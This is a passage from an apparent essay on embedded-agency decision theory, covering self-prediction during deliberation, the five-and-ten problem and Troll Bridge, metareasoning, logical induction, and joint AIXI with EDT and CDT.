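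Hájek also argues that credences about one's options are often natural. Suppose someone has spent weeks choosing between jobs at two universities, and one of them raises its offer by $10,000. She is now more likely to take that job, and she can know this before she decides. If Spohn and Levi were right, her credences about which job she will take would vanish when she began to deliberate and reappear when she finished, and neither change would happen by conditionalization.

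### Updating gaps and transparency

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think such gaps are harmless. They imagine a detective, Miss Marple, who was 75% confident that the butler was guilty until she found new evidence at lunch. While she is still working out what the evidence means, it would be misleading to report that she is 75% confident, and she has not yet reached another figure. Any agent that needs time to update its beliefs will have gaps like this, and deliberation is a way of updating one's beliefs about what one will do.

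This explains only why a credence might be missing. To argue that it must be, Liu and Price draw on the philosopher Richard Moran's account of how people know their own minds. In their example, the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast today. The guest can answer the question about his expectations only by deciding whether to have toast. If he instead studied his past breakfasts and announced a 70% chance of toast, he would be treating his choice as if it were someone else's. Liu and Price conclude that deliberation excludes credences about one's present act that are based on that kind of evidence, but not those that come from the deliberation itself.

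Liu and Price allow that a guest's phone might predict his order while he is still deciding. They don't count the phone as part of the agent, because it isn't responsible for the decision, but they concede that anyone who uses "agent" more broadly will disagree. Their companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), argues that the thesis that agents can't have credences about their own choices while deliberating holds if credences are dispositions to bet, as in Ramsey's work, and fails if one extends that model in a trivial way.

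An epistemic core could do for the decision system what the phone does for the guest, and Liu and Price's argument doesn't rule out building one. But it implies that the decision system shouldn't treat the core's forecast as a substitute for deciding. Joyce agrees, since he considers it a fallacy to reason that you should do something because you are likely to do it.

### Velleman's self-fulfilling beliefs

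David Velleman holds that an agent may believe something if believing it will make it true. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes 2016) illustrates his view with Tamsin, who is choosing between going to bed and staying up to read. Velleman thinks agents want to know what they are doing as they begin to do it. If Tamsin believes that she will stay up, this desire may be just enough to make her stay up, and the same is true of going to bed. She knows that either belief would make itself true. Velleman identifies her decision with the belief she forms, and he thinks she may form either one, even if her total evidence shows that she will do the opposite.

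Tamsin's two beliefs are both fixed points, like belief and disbelief in magic. Every ordinary decision would then have fixed points of this kind, and the agent could not use the evidence to choose between them.

Fernandes accepts that Tamsin's belief is justified once she has it, because she then has evidence that it will come true. But that evidence doesn't justify her in forming the belief, because before she forms either one, she knows only that each would be true if she held it. Fernandes argues that Velleman's account therefore relies on an unexplained ability to believe at will. If Tamsin picks the belief that leads to the better evening, she is making an ordinary decision, and calling that decision a belief does not explain how she makes it.

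Fernandes prefers a weaker form of Levi's view, in which an agent feels free partly because its evidence leaves open what it will decide. This requires only that the agent gives no option a credence of zero. Tamsin can be 70% sure that she will stay up, and plan her morning accordingly, while she is still deciding.

### Garrabrant's definition of knowledge

Garrabrant's own account of these matters in *Knowledge is Freedom* starts from policies. Let $P$ be the set of policies that an agent could carry out, where a policy $\pi$ assigns an act $\pi(e)$ to each possible environment $e$. A fact is a function $\phi$ that sorts the environments into groups, such as those with rain and those without. Suppose we pick a policy $\pi_f$ from $P$ for each value $f$ of the fact, and combine them into the conditional policy

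$$\pi(e)=\pi_{\phi(e)}(e).$$

The agent knows the fact if $P$, its set of available policies, also contains every conditional policy of this kind, so that $P$ is closed under conditioning on the fact. For instance, the walker knows whether it will rain if her options include taking the umbrella only in rain and taking it only in dry weather, as in Garrabrant's later Cartesian frames.

Which act an embedded agent performs is a fact about its environment. Garrabrant shows that an agent with two real options can't know this fact, using a diagonal argument, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list.

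1. Suppose the agent could always do $a$ and could always do $b$, so both constant policies are in $P$.
2. Suppose it also knows which act it performs. It can then combine the two constant policies into "do $b$ if I do $a$, and otherwise do $a$".
3. If the agent follows this policy in an environment where it does $a$, it does $b$. If it follows the policy in an environment where it does not do $a$, it does $a$.
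4. No consistent environment contains an agent that follows this policy, so the policy is not in $P$. The agent therefore doesn't know its own act.

The result depends on Garrabrant's unusual sense of "know", in which knowing a fact means being able to make one's act depend on it. Nobody can make an act depend on itself in every possible way. A diner who has decided on white wine lacks this ability, but she can still be certain that she will order it. So the argument doesn't rule out a core giving the act a credence of 0.7, or even 1.

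But it does limit what the decision system can do with the core's forecast. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that has resolved to do the opposite of whatever it is told it will do. A predictor can't tell this agent a definite prediction and be right, and neither can a core inside the agent. Whether the core can announce a correct prediction therefore depends on how the decision system would respond to it.

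Garrabrant admits that he doesn't know what "could" means in his definition, and finds it annoying that the definition depends on something as confusing as free will. The definition also has some odd consequences. An agent with only one possible act knows everything, including what it will do, because there is no conditional policy that it can't carry out. An agent that has time to work out whether a number is even or whether it is large, but not both, has more policies than an agent that can only work out whether the number is even. Yet only the second agent fully knows whether the number is even, because the first can't combine all of its extra policies. These consequences suggest that the definition captures a kind of control over one's response to a fact more than it captures belief.

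### The five-and-ten problem

A more serious difficulty arises when an agent uses its beliefs about its own act to compare its options. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants only money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it keeps whichever bill it takes. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple program for such an agent. The agent can read its own source code and that of its world, and it searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take 5, I get $x$, and if I take 10, I get $y$", where $x$ and $y$ may be 0, 5 or 10. It takes 5 if it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, and otherwise it takes 10.

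It looks as if the search must fail, so that the agent takes 10. But if the search is long enough, the agent takes 5. The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Where $\Box P$ means that a formal system can prove $P$, Löb's theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P.$$

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it can prove $P$. It can therefore prove this conditional only for statements it can prove anyway, even if everything it proves is true. For instance, a consistent system can't prove that it will never prove a falsehood such as $0=1$.

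Let $P$ be the statement "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". The agent can reason within its system as follows.

1. Suppose $P$ has a proof that the search is long enough to find.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take 5 when it finds the proof.
3. The world will then pay 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent will not take 10. In logic, "if $X$, then $Y$" counts as true whenever $X$ is false, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
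5. Therefore, if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove $P$.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the ten dollars because it has proved that taking them would bring it nothing, but the statement it proved is true only because it rejects them. More thinking won't help, since the proof contains no mistake.

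In the magic example, belief and disbelief were both correct, and something had to choose between them. This agent has no such choice, because by Löb's theorem its program and logic together lead it to the worse result. The case is also a problem for anyone who judges the core only by accuracy, because everything the core has proved is true. The error is treating "if I take 10, I get 0" as information about what taking 10 would bring.

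Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. If the agent is certain that it won't take 10, calculating its expected payoff conditional on taking 10 requires dividing zero by zero. A little uncertainty makes the division possible, but the result may not be sensible. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will then associate going right with the other problems that damage would cause, so it will keep going left.

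The program above favours 5 because it takes 10 only by default. A fairer agent would search through all proofs about its payoffs, shortest first, and in this simple world it would take 10. But spurious proofs can be short too. In a world that behaves the same way but is harder to analyse, the genuine proof is longer and the spurious one hardly changes, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

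### Acting against proofs and exploring at random

One repair is the chicken rule, under which an agent first looks for a proof that it won't perform some act and, if it finds one, performs that act immediately. So if the agent's logic is consistent, the agent can never prove that it won't perform an act. The rule blocks the spurious proof at the second step. The system can no longer conclude from a proof of $P$ that the agent will take 5, because the agent would take 10 if it had also proved that it wouldn't take 10. To rule out that second proof, the system would have to prove its own consistency, which by Löb's theorem it can't do if it is consistent.

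For an agent with credences, the corresponding rule is to perform any act to which it assigns zero credence. Every act then has a positive credence, so the agent can always calculate its expected payoff conditional on the act. The rule doesn't give the agent any experience of acts it rarely performs, but random exploration does, by making the agent try each act with some small probability.

An agent that explores by picking a bill at random in 2% of rounds takes the five dollars in 1% of them, so it loses an average of 5 cents a round. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore, or it may treat those rounds as special and learn nothing from them about other rounds.

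Even with unlimited practice, an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from exploration, because what happens when it does something unpredictably may differ from what happens when it does the same thing on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the applicant's source code and wants a guard who doesn't steal. A theft committed as a random experiment may go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or regards it as an accident. An applicant who concluded from such thefts that stealing is profitable, and adopted it as a policy, would not get the job.

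### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* presents results by Sam Eisenstat that count against both repairs. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which in the simplest version means that the agent's logic is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, wading is worth 0, and the explosion is worth −10. The agent looks for proofs about the payoff of each act and performs the act with the highest payoff it can prove.

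The agent's system can reason about crossing in the following way.

1. Suppose the agent crosses, although it has proved that crossing brings −10.
2. By its program, it crosses only if it has also proved that crossing brings 10 or 0.
3. It has then proved two different payoffs for an act that it does perform, so its logic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing brings −10.
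5. So if the system can prove that crossing brings −10, crossing does bring −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove that crossing brings −10, and the agent wades through the stream.

This agent's decision not to cross is defensible, because it acts only on proofs and can't prove that its logic is consistent. Its reason is stranger, because it is certain there will be an explosion if it crosses, when it should be uncertain. It seems to think that crossing would make its logic inconsistent.

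An agent that weighs probabilities can also refuse to cross. Suppose it follows the chicken rule for credences, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because its credence in crossing was zero. If the agent gave the explosion a one-in-a-million chance, crossing would be worth almost 10. But a similar proof makes the agent certain that crossing leads to the explosion, so it stays off the bridge even if the explosion would leave it only 0.000001 worse off than not crossing.

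The result also extends to agents that explore, if the troll treats random exploration as a dumb reason to cross. Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to statements one has not yet proved. *Troll Bridge* reports, without giving the proof, that an agent using logical induction may cross safely for a long time, then find the argument and stop crossing. An agent that learns only from rewards can avoid this if it starts confident enough, because it never considers the proof.

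A commenter defended the agent's reasoning by arguing that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe and therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply compares this to chess. A player assessing a move shouldn't assume that she would have to be mad to make it and would therefore play the rest of the game badly. If she does, she might reject a good move just because it looks mad, even though it looks mad only because she rejects it. This reply is convincing for chess, where the player's sanity has no effect on the value of the move. In *Troll Bridge* the troll does respond to the agent's reasons, so the agent can't ignore them, but it should still be able to assign them a reasonable probability.

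The agent goes wrong by treating its act as evidence about its own logic, much as EDT treats taking one box as evidence about the prediction. Under CDT, the agent would treat crossing as an intervention, so its credence in an inconsistency would stay low and it would cross. But to calculate this, it needs a model in which the act can change while the logic that produces the act stays the same. Demski and Garrabrant list reasoning about such cases as an open problem. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* defends EDT on the grounds that a bookmaker can exploit any agent whose expectations about an act differ from its expectations conditional on the act, but it accepts that Troll Bridge is a real problem for EDT.

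Giving up the chicken rule is no solution either, because the more common spurious proofs would return.

### Herrmann's naturalized decision theory

In his dissertation, Daniel Herrmann sets two requirements for a decision theory whose agent regards itself as part of nature. The richness requirement is that the agent's model covers everything the agent reasons about, including its own reasoning, and that the agent has the same kinds of attitude towards itself as towards anything else. The austerity requirement is that the model contains only what the agent thinks might really happen.

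Savage's theory gives the agent no credences about its acts and requires it to have preferences among gambles that could not exist. Jeffrey's theory does better because it treats an act as a proposition like any other, with its own credence and utility. Herrmann objects that the theory leaves out how the agent identifies its options. Jeffrey describes an act as a proposition that the agent has the power to make true, but the agent's credences and utilities don't determine which propositions those are.

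Herrmann's answer is a condition he calls desirability tracking. Roughly, an agent regards a matter as under its control if learning that an option is better makes the option more probable. He illustrates this with the titan Hyperion, who wants to fight Apollo unless Apollo's sister Artemis joins in. A prophetess may tell Hyperion in advance whether Artemis will. Suppose Hyperion has credence 0.3 that he will hear that Artemis is coming. If he hears this, he will certainly not fight, and otherwise he certainly will, so his present credence that he will fight is 0.7. The strict version of the condition requires that, for each option, some possible news, or the absence of news, would make that option the best and make the agent certain to take it. A weaker version requires only that the news make the best option more probable, so it covers someone who can try to do something but may fail.

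A core could calculate the 0.7, but it would need information about what Hyperion wants. It would use his wants as facts about him, as an onlooker would, so this is not wishful thinking. Still, a core that predicts the agent's acts must have information about the agent's goals.

Herrmann leaves open whether desirability tracking is enough for control, and there is some reason to doubt that it is. Suppose a doctor sees a patient's test results whenever the patient does, and always prescribes the drug that the results favour. When the patient learns that a drug is better for her, her credence that she will receive it rises, yet the doctor makes the choice. Herrmann mentions that one could add a causal condition. This might exclude the case, but it would also bring back the question of what it means for an act to cause something.

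Herrmann's account also doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. He lets an agent be uncertain about logical facts and treats finishing a calculation as a way of learning, so the agent can begin with a positive credence in taking each bill. But he assumes that it already has sensible utilities conditional on each act. An agent that has proved that taking 10 brings nothing will become certain that it will take 5, so its credences will track what it regards as desirable even though it takes the wrong bill.

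### Whether choice has to come first

If Garrabrant is right that the trouble comes from proving, before deciding, what one will do, an agent must choose before it settles its beliefs about that choice. Here "before" refers more to the order of reasoning than to time. It doesn't follow that the agent must choose before it settles its other beliefs. The walker can set her credence in rain at 0.60 before she decides about the umbrella.

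A defender of the separate core could therefore make an exception for the agent's own act. The core would predict what follows from each option, but its credence about the act would stay provisional until the decision system had finished. In Hájek's example, it would predict that his wife will worry if he goes to Iraq and won't if he goes to Italy. This exception would meet Liu and Price's concerns without referring to what the agent wants.

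The exception helps only if the core can work out what follows from each option. In the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge, the agent's conclusions about its options follow from its logic and its program, but the agent chooses badly when it relies on them. To reach better conclusions, the core would need a rule for supposing that the agent performs an act it might not perform, and EDT and CDT use different rules. The theory of choice therefore determines part of what the core has to calculate, though the agent's goals need not affect the answers.

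This matters more when more of the world is connected with the agent's act. For the walker, the exception covers little more than whether she takes her umbrella. If an agent is among copies of itself, or among people who can predict it well, the exception also covers much of what those copies or people will do.

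## Deciding what to think about

An agent has to calculate what follows from each option, and one smaller than its world can't do every calculation that bears on its choices. Demski and Garrabrant's Alexei may not know which video game he is playing, but he always knows how a given game would respond to his button presses. Emmy can also be unsure what follows from things she already knows. She can reduce this logical uncertainty by thinking, without new observations.

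*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of being offered £100 to find the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The rules of probability require you to be confident of the answer, 181 and 457, because it follows from arithmetic you already accept, but you probably aren't. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how demanding these rules are. If one statement implies another, an agent must be at least as confident of the second as of the first. In logic, every statement implies every true statement. So if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

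### The value of a calculation

Suppose an agent must choose between option A, worth 10, and option B, worth either 0 or 16. B's worth follows from what the agent already knows, but the agent hasn't done the calculation and gives the two values equal credence. B then has an expected worth of 8, so an agent that doesn't calculate takes A and gets 10. If the agent calculates first, half the time it will find that B is worth 16 and take B, and half the time it will take A. It can expect 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10 = 13, so the calculation is worth doing if it reduces the agent's payoff by less than 3.

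In general, let $U(a)$ be the present expected utility of an act $a$, and $U'(a)$ its expected utility once the calculation is finished. The net value of the calculation is

$$\mathbf{E}\big[\max_a U'(a)\big]-\max_a U(a)-\text{cost}.$$

This is the comparison in Good's theorem on free evidence, except that the agent is considering a calculation instead of an observation, and the calculation isn't free. In 1968 Good applied decision theory to the way game-playing programs search for moves. Eric Horvitz, and Stuart Russell with Eric Wefald, later developed the idea into a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about what to reason about. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu 1999), a summary of Russell and Wefald's account, lists two cases in which a calculation isn't worthwhile: when the time it takes outweighs the gain, and when it can't change the agent's choice. The second case would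 arise if A were worth 20, because the agent would then take A whatever B was worth.

Two agents with the same evidence can end up with different credences because they want different things. If doing the calculation lowers an agent's utility by 1, an agent that values A at 10 will do it and become certain of B's worth, while one that values A at 20 will skip it and keep its credence of one half. Garrabrant had this kind of influence in mind when he argued that choosing what to think about brings the decision system into the epistemic system. Slepnev agreed that deciding which theorem to prove next is a great use of decision theory.

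The formula can mislead an agent that applies it to one calculation at a time. Suppose B's value depends on two unknown digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and B is worth 16 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Calculating one digit leaves B's expected value at 8, so the agent sees no benefit in that step and never starts, even though calculating both digits is worth 3.

Callaway, Gul and colleagues built a program that learns a policy for choosing calculations in such problems. Their method uses the observation that a calculation's value lies between its value if the agent acts right after it and the value of perfect information. In this example those bounds are 0 and 3. The program performed close to the best possible in tests on deciding when to stop, dividing effort between competing options, and planning. It was still useful in a simulated emergency after they accounted for the computation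 that the metareasoning itself required.

### The regress

Working out whether a calculation is worth the resources it uses takes another calculation, which also uses resources. A commenter on Garrabrant's post worried that this could lead to endless recursion, because the agent might first have to work out whether the second calculation is worthwhile.

The question of what to think about doesn't arise in standard decision theory, which assumes that thinking is never needed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares turning left, turning right, and sitting down to compute which is better. If computing lowers utility at all, it is generally worse than one of the other two, because an ideal agent is already certain of everything its evidence entails and so knows which way to turn. For such an agent, calculating B's worth would have no value. The calculation has a value of 3 only if we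 treat its result as an unknown event, and a theory of credences for agents that are not logically omniscient has to justify doing so. In 1967 Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that would account for the time and effort of thinking. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) still describes a complete decision theory that accounts for the resources computation uses as a larger goal for future work.

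In practice the regress often does little harm, because each further level can save less. Suppose half of an agent's decisions are like the choice between A and B, with a calculation that uses up 1 unit of value. In the other half B is worth 0 or 9, so the calculation can't change the choice. If the agent always calculates, it gains 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 per decision on average. If a quick check that uses up 0.1 can tell the two cases apart, it gains 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.9. Another check on whether to run the quick check could add at most 0.1, even if it used up nothing. Horvitz's dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, describes a similar result with Protos, a program that tracks its own progress on a problem to find the best time to stop computing and act. Horvitz reports that it can be worth using part of a reasoning budget to decide how to solve the problem.

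At some level, though, the agent has to follow a rule without first deliberating about it. Russell and Wefald's theory of bounded optimality permits this. Furcy (1999), summarizing their book *Do the right thing*, defines bounded optimal agents as those that act optimally given their limited computational resources. This standard can apply to the agent's program as a whole, so the program doesn't have to contain a justification of each step. A chess program that spends two minutes on every move may be the best available for its machine even if it never calculates whether two minutes is the right amount. According to Furcy, Russell and Wefald also stress compilation, which lets an agent reach the same decisions faster.

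This moves the problem to whoever looks for the best program, since designers have limited time too. But a designer can think once about a rule that the agent will use thousands of times. Evolution and learning can also produce good rules that nobody has deliberated about.

The regress therefore doesn't refute Garrabrant's argument. If an agent uses a fixed rule to choose calculations by what is at stake, its goals still influence its credences. To prevent that influence entirely, a defender of the separate core would have to make the core run its calculations on a schedule that doesn't depend on the agent's goals. Garrabrant and his colleagues had already designed a core of that kind.

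### Logical induction

A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities every day, while a slow deductive process, such as a program that lists theorems, proves more and more sentences. The inductor should assign high probabilities to provable sentences well before the process proves them.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if false, so a probability of 0.75 means anyone can buy or sell a share for 75 cents. The buyers and sellers are programs called traders. Each day, a trader produces an order that may depend on the prices so far.

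Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the deductive process proves the sentence, the trader might lose everything it has paid. After the proof, every share it holds is worth a dollar, and the trader gains 50 cents on each new one. The trader exploits the market, because its possible losses never exceed a fixed amount while its profits grow without limit.

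For the exact definition, let $T_i$ be the trader's order on day $i$, including the cash it pays or receives. Let $\mathcal{W}_n$ be the set of ways to label sentences true or false that obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agree with everything proved by day $n$. Write $W(T_i)$ for the value of the order under such a labelling $W$. The trader exploits the market if the set

$$\Big\{\sum_{i\le n}W(T_i)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ W\in\mathcal{W}_n\Big\}$$

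has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to produce its order for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

The criterion is a weakened ban on Dutch books. The original ban is too strong for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker can beat her just by knowing a logical fact that she doesn't. The weaker ban requires her to withstand only efficient traders, and it allows her to lose some money to them before she corrects her prices.

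A trader can profit without an opinion about whether a particular sentence is true. Suppose "$X$ or $Y$" can be proved but neither $X$ nor $Y$ can, and shares in $X$ and $Y$ cost 20 and 30 cents. A trader that buys ten of each pays 5 dollars for a holding worth at least 10. If prices like these persisted, it could repeat the trade forever, so an inductor's prices can't keep this pattern. Similar arguments show that every price converges and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If a price swung back and forth forever, for example, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

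The inductor can also assign sensible probabilities to statements before they can be proved or disproved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and checking its output for the input $n$ takes far more than $n$ days. The probability that the inductor assigns on day $n$ to the output for $n$ being 0, 1 or 2 still approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The probability it assigns to a digit of π being 7 approaches 10% for digits too far along for any efficient trader to predict.

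The market must also price sentences about its own prices. One such sentence is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above, no price would balance their orders. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each order to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader and sets each day's prices so that this trader can make almost no profit. A computer could run the algorithm in principle, but it is far too slow to use, and nobody can calculate in general how long a price will take to become accurate.

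### Whether a market of traders is a decision system

The traders in a logical inductor are programs that issue orders, and they need not pursue anything, even though the terms "trader" and "profit" suggest decision makers. The algorithm lists these programs in some order and limits how much each can lose. The payoffs depend on which sentences are true, so changing the agent's goals would not change the prices, except for sentences about the agent itself. A logical inductor is therefore, in its design, a self-contained epistemic core. Richard Ngo's *agents as webs of beliefs* likewise classes such inductors as epistemic processes and not agents, then asks how one might be made to choose actions.

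The justification for logical induction is less clearly separate from the norms of decision, because its criterion concerns bets. Someone who denies that belief is willingness to bet can object again here. But Garrabrant and colleagues also defend the criterion by its consequences, such as calibration and consistency in the limit, and a separatist can value these without caring about money.

Garrabrant thus co-wrote the best-developed example of the kind of system he argued against in 2018. "Logical Induction", the 2016 paper, describes the goal of a reasoner that could concentrate on the claims relevant to a decision and think only until the right decision was clear. It concedes that its algorithm does neither and has no obvious mechanism for steering it. It speculates that a separate program with limited resources could consult a partly trained inductor about which mathematical facts are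 relevant, and sometimes decide to train it further. In that arrangement, the decision system would choose the questions for the inductor to answer.

Adding a decision rule to an inductor creates new difficulties. In one case from *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a predictor pays a large reward to an agent it expects to take five dollars instead of ten. The agent learns to take the ten almost every time and misses the reward. In another case, the agent knows the value of a bit that the predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects it to take the five when the bit is 0. An agent that knows the bit is 0 takes the ten because it is worth more than the five. It would have done better to choose its policy before taking the bit's value into account.

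Demski draws a more general lesson from logical induction. In a discussion on LessWrong, he objected that decision theorists usually treat epistemics as a separate problem and take an agent's uncertain beliefs as given. They then study what the agent should do, but not how it learns to act. An agent that isn't logically omniscient may understand its situation without having learned how to respond to it. Demski therefore thinks we can't expect any single decision to be correct, only that the agent's decisions improve over time, as a logical inductor's prices do.

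Another participant replied that the single decision should come first, because people recognized that cats pursue goals long before anyone understood the evolution that produced them, and because a cat has only a short life in which to improve. Demski answered that cats don't get everything right first time either, and that researchers have neglected learning because single decisions are easier to analyse. But he conceded that theories about the long run tend to avoid finite problems. This concession is serious, since an agent with ten seconds to find the factors of 82,717 gains nothing from a guarantee about the limit. Still, Callaway and colleagues' program supports his main point, because it learns how to decide, and a theory that assigned all learning to the core would leave out that kind of learning.

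A recent sequence of LessWrong posts, written under Ngo's mentorship, is an attempt to build a theory of embedded agency on logical induction. One of its two lines of research treats actions as beliefs that make themselves true. The other concerns the order in which the algorithm lists its traders. The algorithm satisfies the criterion with any order, but traders listed early have more influence on the prices, and Garrabrant has shown that a bad order can make an agent fail the five-and-ten problem. The sequence suggests interpreting this as a preference for the five dollars.

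If that is right, even a core without access to goals has something like goals built into it. But the comparison seems only partly apt. The order of the traders affects both the price of a theorem about primes and the price of a sentence about dollar bills, and proofs eventually correct the theorem's price. The bias can last only where the agent's own behaviour keeps it from seeing the evidence that would correct the price, for instance if it never takes the ten dollars and so never finds out what happens when it does.

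The sequence also argues that the criterion is too demanding for a theory of limited agents. An efficient trader can calculate the $n$th binary digit of π by day $n$, so the inductor's prices for these digits must become accurate on the same schedule, whether or not anyone needs the digits. The algorithm also cannot permanently exclude an unpromising trader, because that trader might be the one that exploits the market. A limited agent has to ignore most questions, and it needs information about what matters to it to choose the right ones to ignore.

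### Choosing questions and choosing answers

Letting an agent choose questions according to its goals may seem to bring back wishful thinking, because the agent could look only where it expects good news. Suppose the walker sees a dark sky, has a credence of 0.60 in rain, and wants to leave her umbrella at home. She can look up three forecasts, each of which is right 75% of the time, regardless of the weather and the other forecasts. She decides to stop at the first forecast of dry weather.

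| Forecasts she reads | Probability | Credence in rain, using all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Rain, dry | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Rain, rain, dry | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Rain, rain, rain | 0.26 | 0.98 |

Suppose she ignores her stopping rule and treats the last forecast as if it were the only one she had read. She finds a forecast for dry weather 74% of the time, and her credence in rain then falls to 0.33. A walk without the umbrella now seems worth 6.7, so she leaves it at home. Her real expected utility from this procedure is 5.5, less than the 6 she would get by taking the umbrella without reading any forecasts.

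If she updates on every forecast she has read, the same search helps her. She leaves the umbrella at home only when the first forecast is for dry weather, and her expected utility is 6.3. She doesn't need to take her stopping rule into account, because the sequence "rain, rain, dry" is just as probable in each kind of weather as it would be if she had planned to read three forecasts.

The rule matters if she now remembers only that her search ended with a forecast for dry weather. Such a search ends that way 98% of the time in dry weather and 58% of the time in rain. Bayes' theorem then gives a credence in rain of 0.47, so she takes the umbrella. She has gained nothing from the search, but it hasn't misled her.

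The credences in the table, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.60, which was her credence before she started. This holds for any stopping rule. She can choose which forecasts to read, but as long as she updates correctly, she cannot expect any choice to make her more confident of dry weather. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a related result for calculations. In the long run, an inductor's current price for a sentence matches its current expectation of that sentence's later price.

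A decision system can therefore choose which questions the core considers without determining its answers, provided the core accounts for how the results were selected. A core with unlimited memory could do this by keeping every result. An embedded agent has to forget most results, so its core needs information about the decision system's selection rule, which may depend on the agent's goals. The core would use those goals only as facts, as it does when predicting the agent's acts.

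This separation can fail when the questions concern the agent's own action. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that finds the spurious proof first takes the five dollars, so a rule about which proofs to search for first can also determine which bill it takes.

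## Agents that predict their own actions along with the world

The agent in the five-and-ten problem reasons about its act by searching for proofs. An agent that learns from experience could instead predict its acts the way it predicts everything else. AIXI doesn't do this, because it treats actions as inputs. The simplest way to embed AIXI is to use a single probability distribution over the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI.

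### One distribution over acts and percepts

Each of joint AIXI's hypotheses $\nu_i$ gives a probability to every sequence of actions and percepts, so it describes the agent as well as the environment. Let $h$ be the history so far, $a$ an act that the agent is considering, and $e$ a percept that might follow. Joint AIXI predicts the percept by conditioning on the act:

$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\sum_i w_i(h,a)\,\nu_i(e\mid h,a).$$

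The weight $w_i(h,a)$ is the agent's credence in the hypothesis $\nu_i$ after updating on both the history and the act. In ordinary AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts well, while in joint AIXI it also gains weight by predicting acts well, including the act under consideration. When joint AIXI considers pressing a red button, it gives more credence to hypotheses on which it was likely to press red, and so to whatever else those hypotheses imply about the world.

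Conditioning on the act is only one way to use a joint model, and whichever rule the designer adds settles the agent's decision theory.

### Conditioning and intervening

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, derive both theories from one model, in which a hidden state $s$ may influence both the agent's act $a$ and its percept $e$. The act may also influence the percept.

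EDT and CDT differ only in the credence they give to the hidden state when evaluating an act:

$$P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,P(e\mid s,a),\qquad P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_s P(s)\,P(e\mid s,a).$$

EDT agents use the formula on the left, which updates the credence in the hidden state on the act. CDT agents use the formula on the right, where "do" marks the act as an intervention that leaves that credence unchanged.

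In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against a near-copy of itself, and the two choose at the same time. Suppose the agent's joint distribution is as follows, with its own payoffs in brackets.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.45 (3) | 0.05 (0) |
| Agent defects | 0.05 (5) | 0.45 (1) |

If the agent conditions on cooperating, its credence that the twin cooperates is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, and cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If it conditions on defecting, that credence falls to 0.1, and defecting is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. EDT therefore favours cooperating. CDT treats the twin's act as a hidden state that the agent can't influence, so the agent's credence that the twin cooperates stays at 0.5 for both options. Cooperating is then worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and defecting is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, so CDT favours defecting.

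EDT needs only the four probabilities in the table, but CDT also needs to know how the agent's act and the twin's are causally related. Suppose the agent has the same four credences because it thinks a machine reads its choice and makes the twin match it 90% of the time. The agent's act then influences the twin's, so intervening on it changes both, and CDT agrees with EDT in valuing cooperating at 2.7 and defecting at 1.4. Everitt and colleagues show that any model of this kind can be rewritten with only one hidden state, without changing the probability of any sequence of acts and percepts. The rewriting leaves an EDT agent's choices unchanged, but it makes a CDT agent agree with an EDT agent that conditions only on its next act. They regard deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state as an open problem.

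If a core outputs only a joint distribution, an EDT agent can therefore use it to decide what to do, but a CDT agent cannot. No amount of data on acts and percepts would fix this, because the two models fit all such data equally well.

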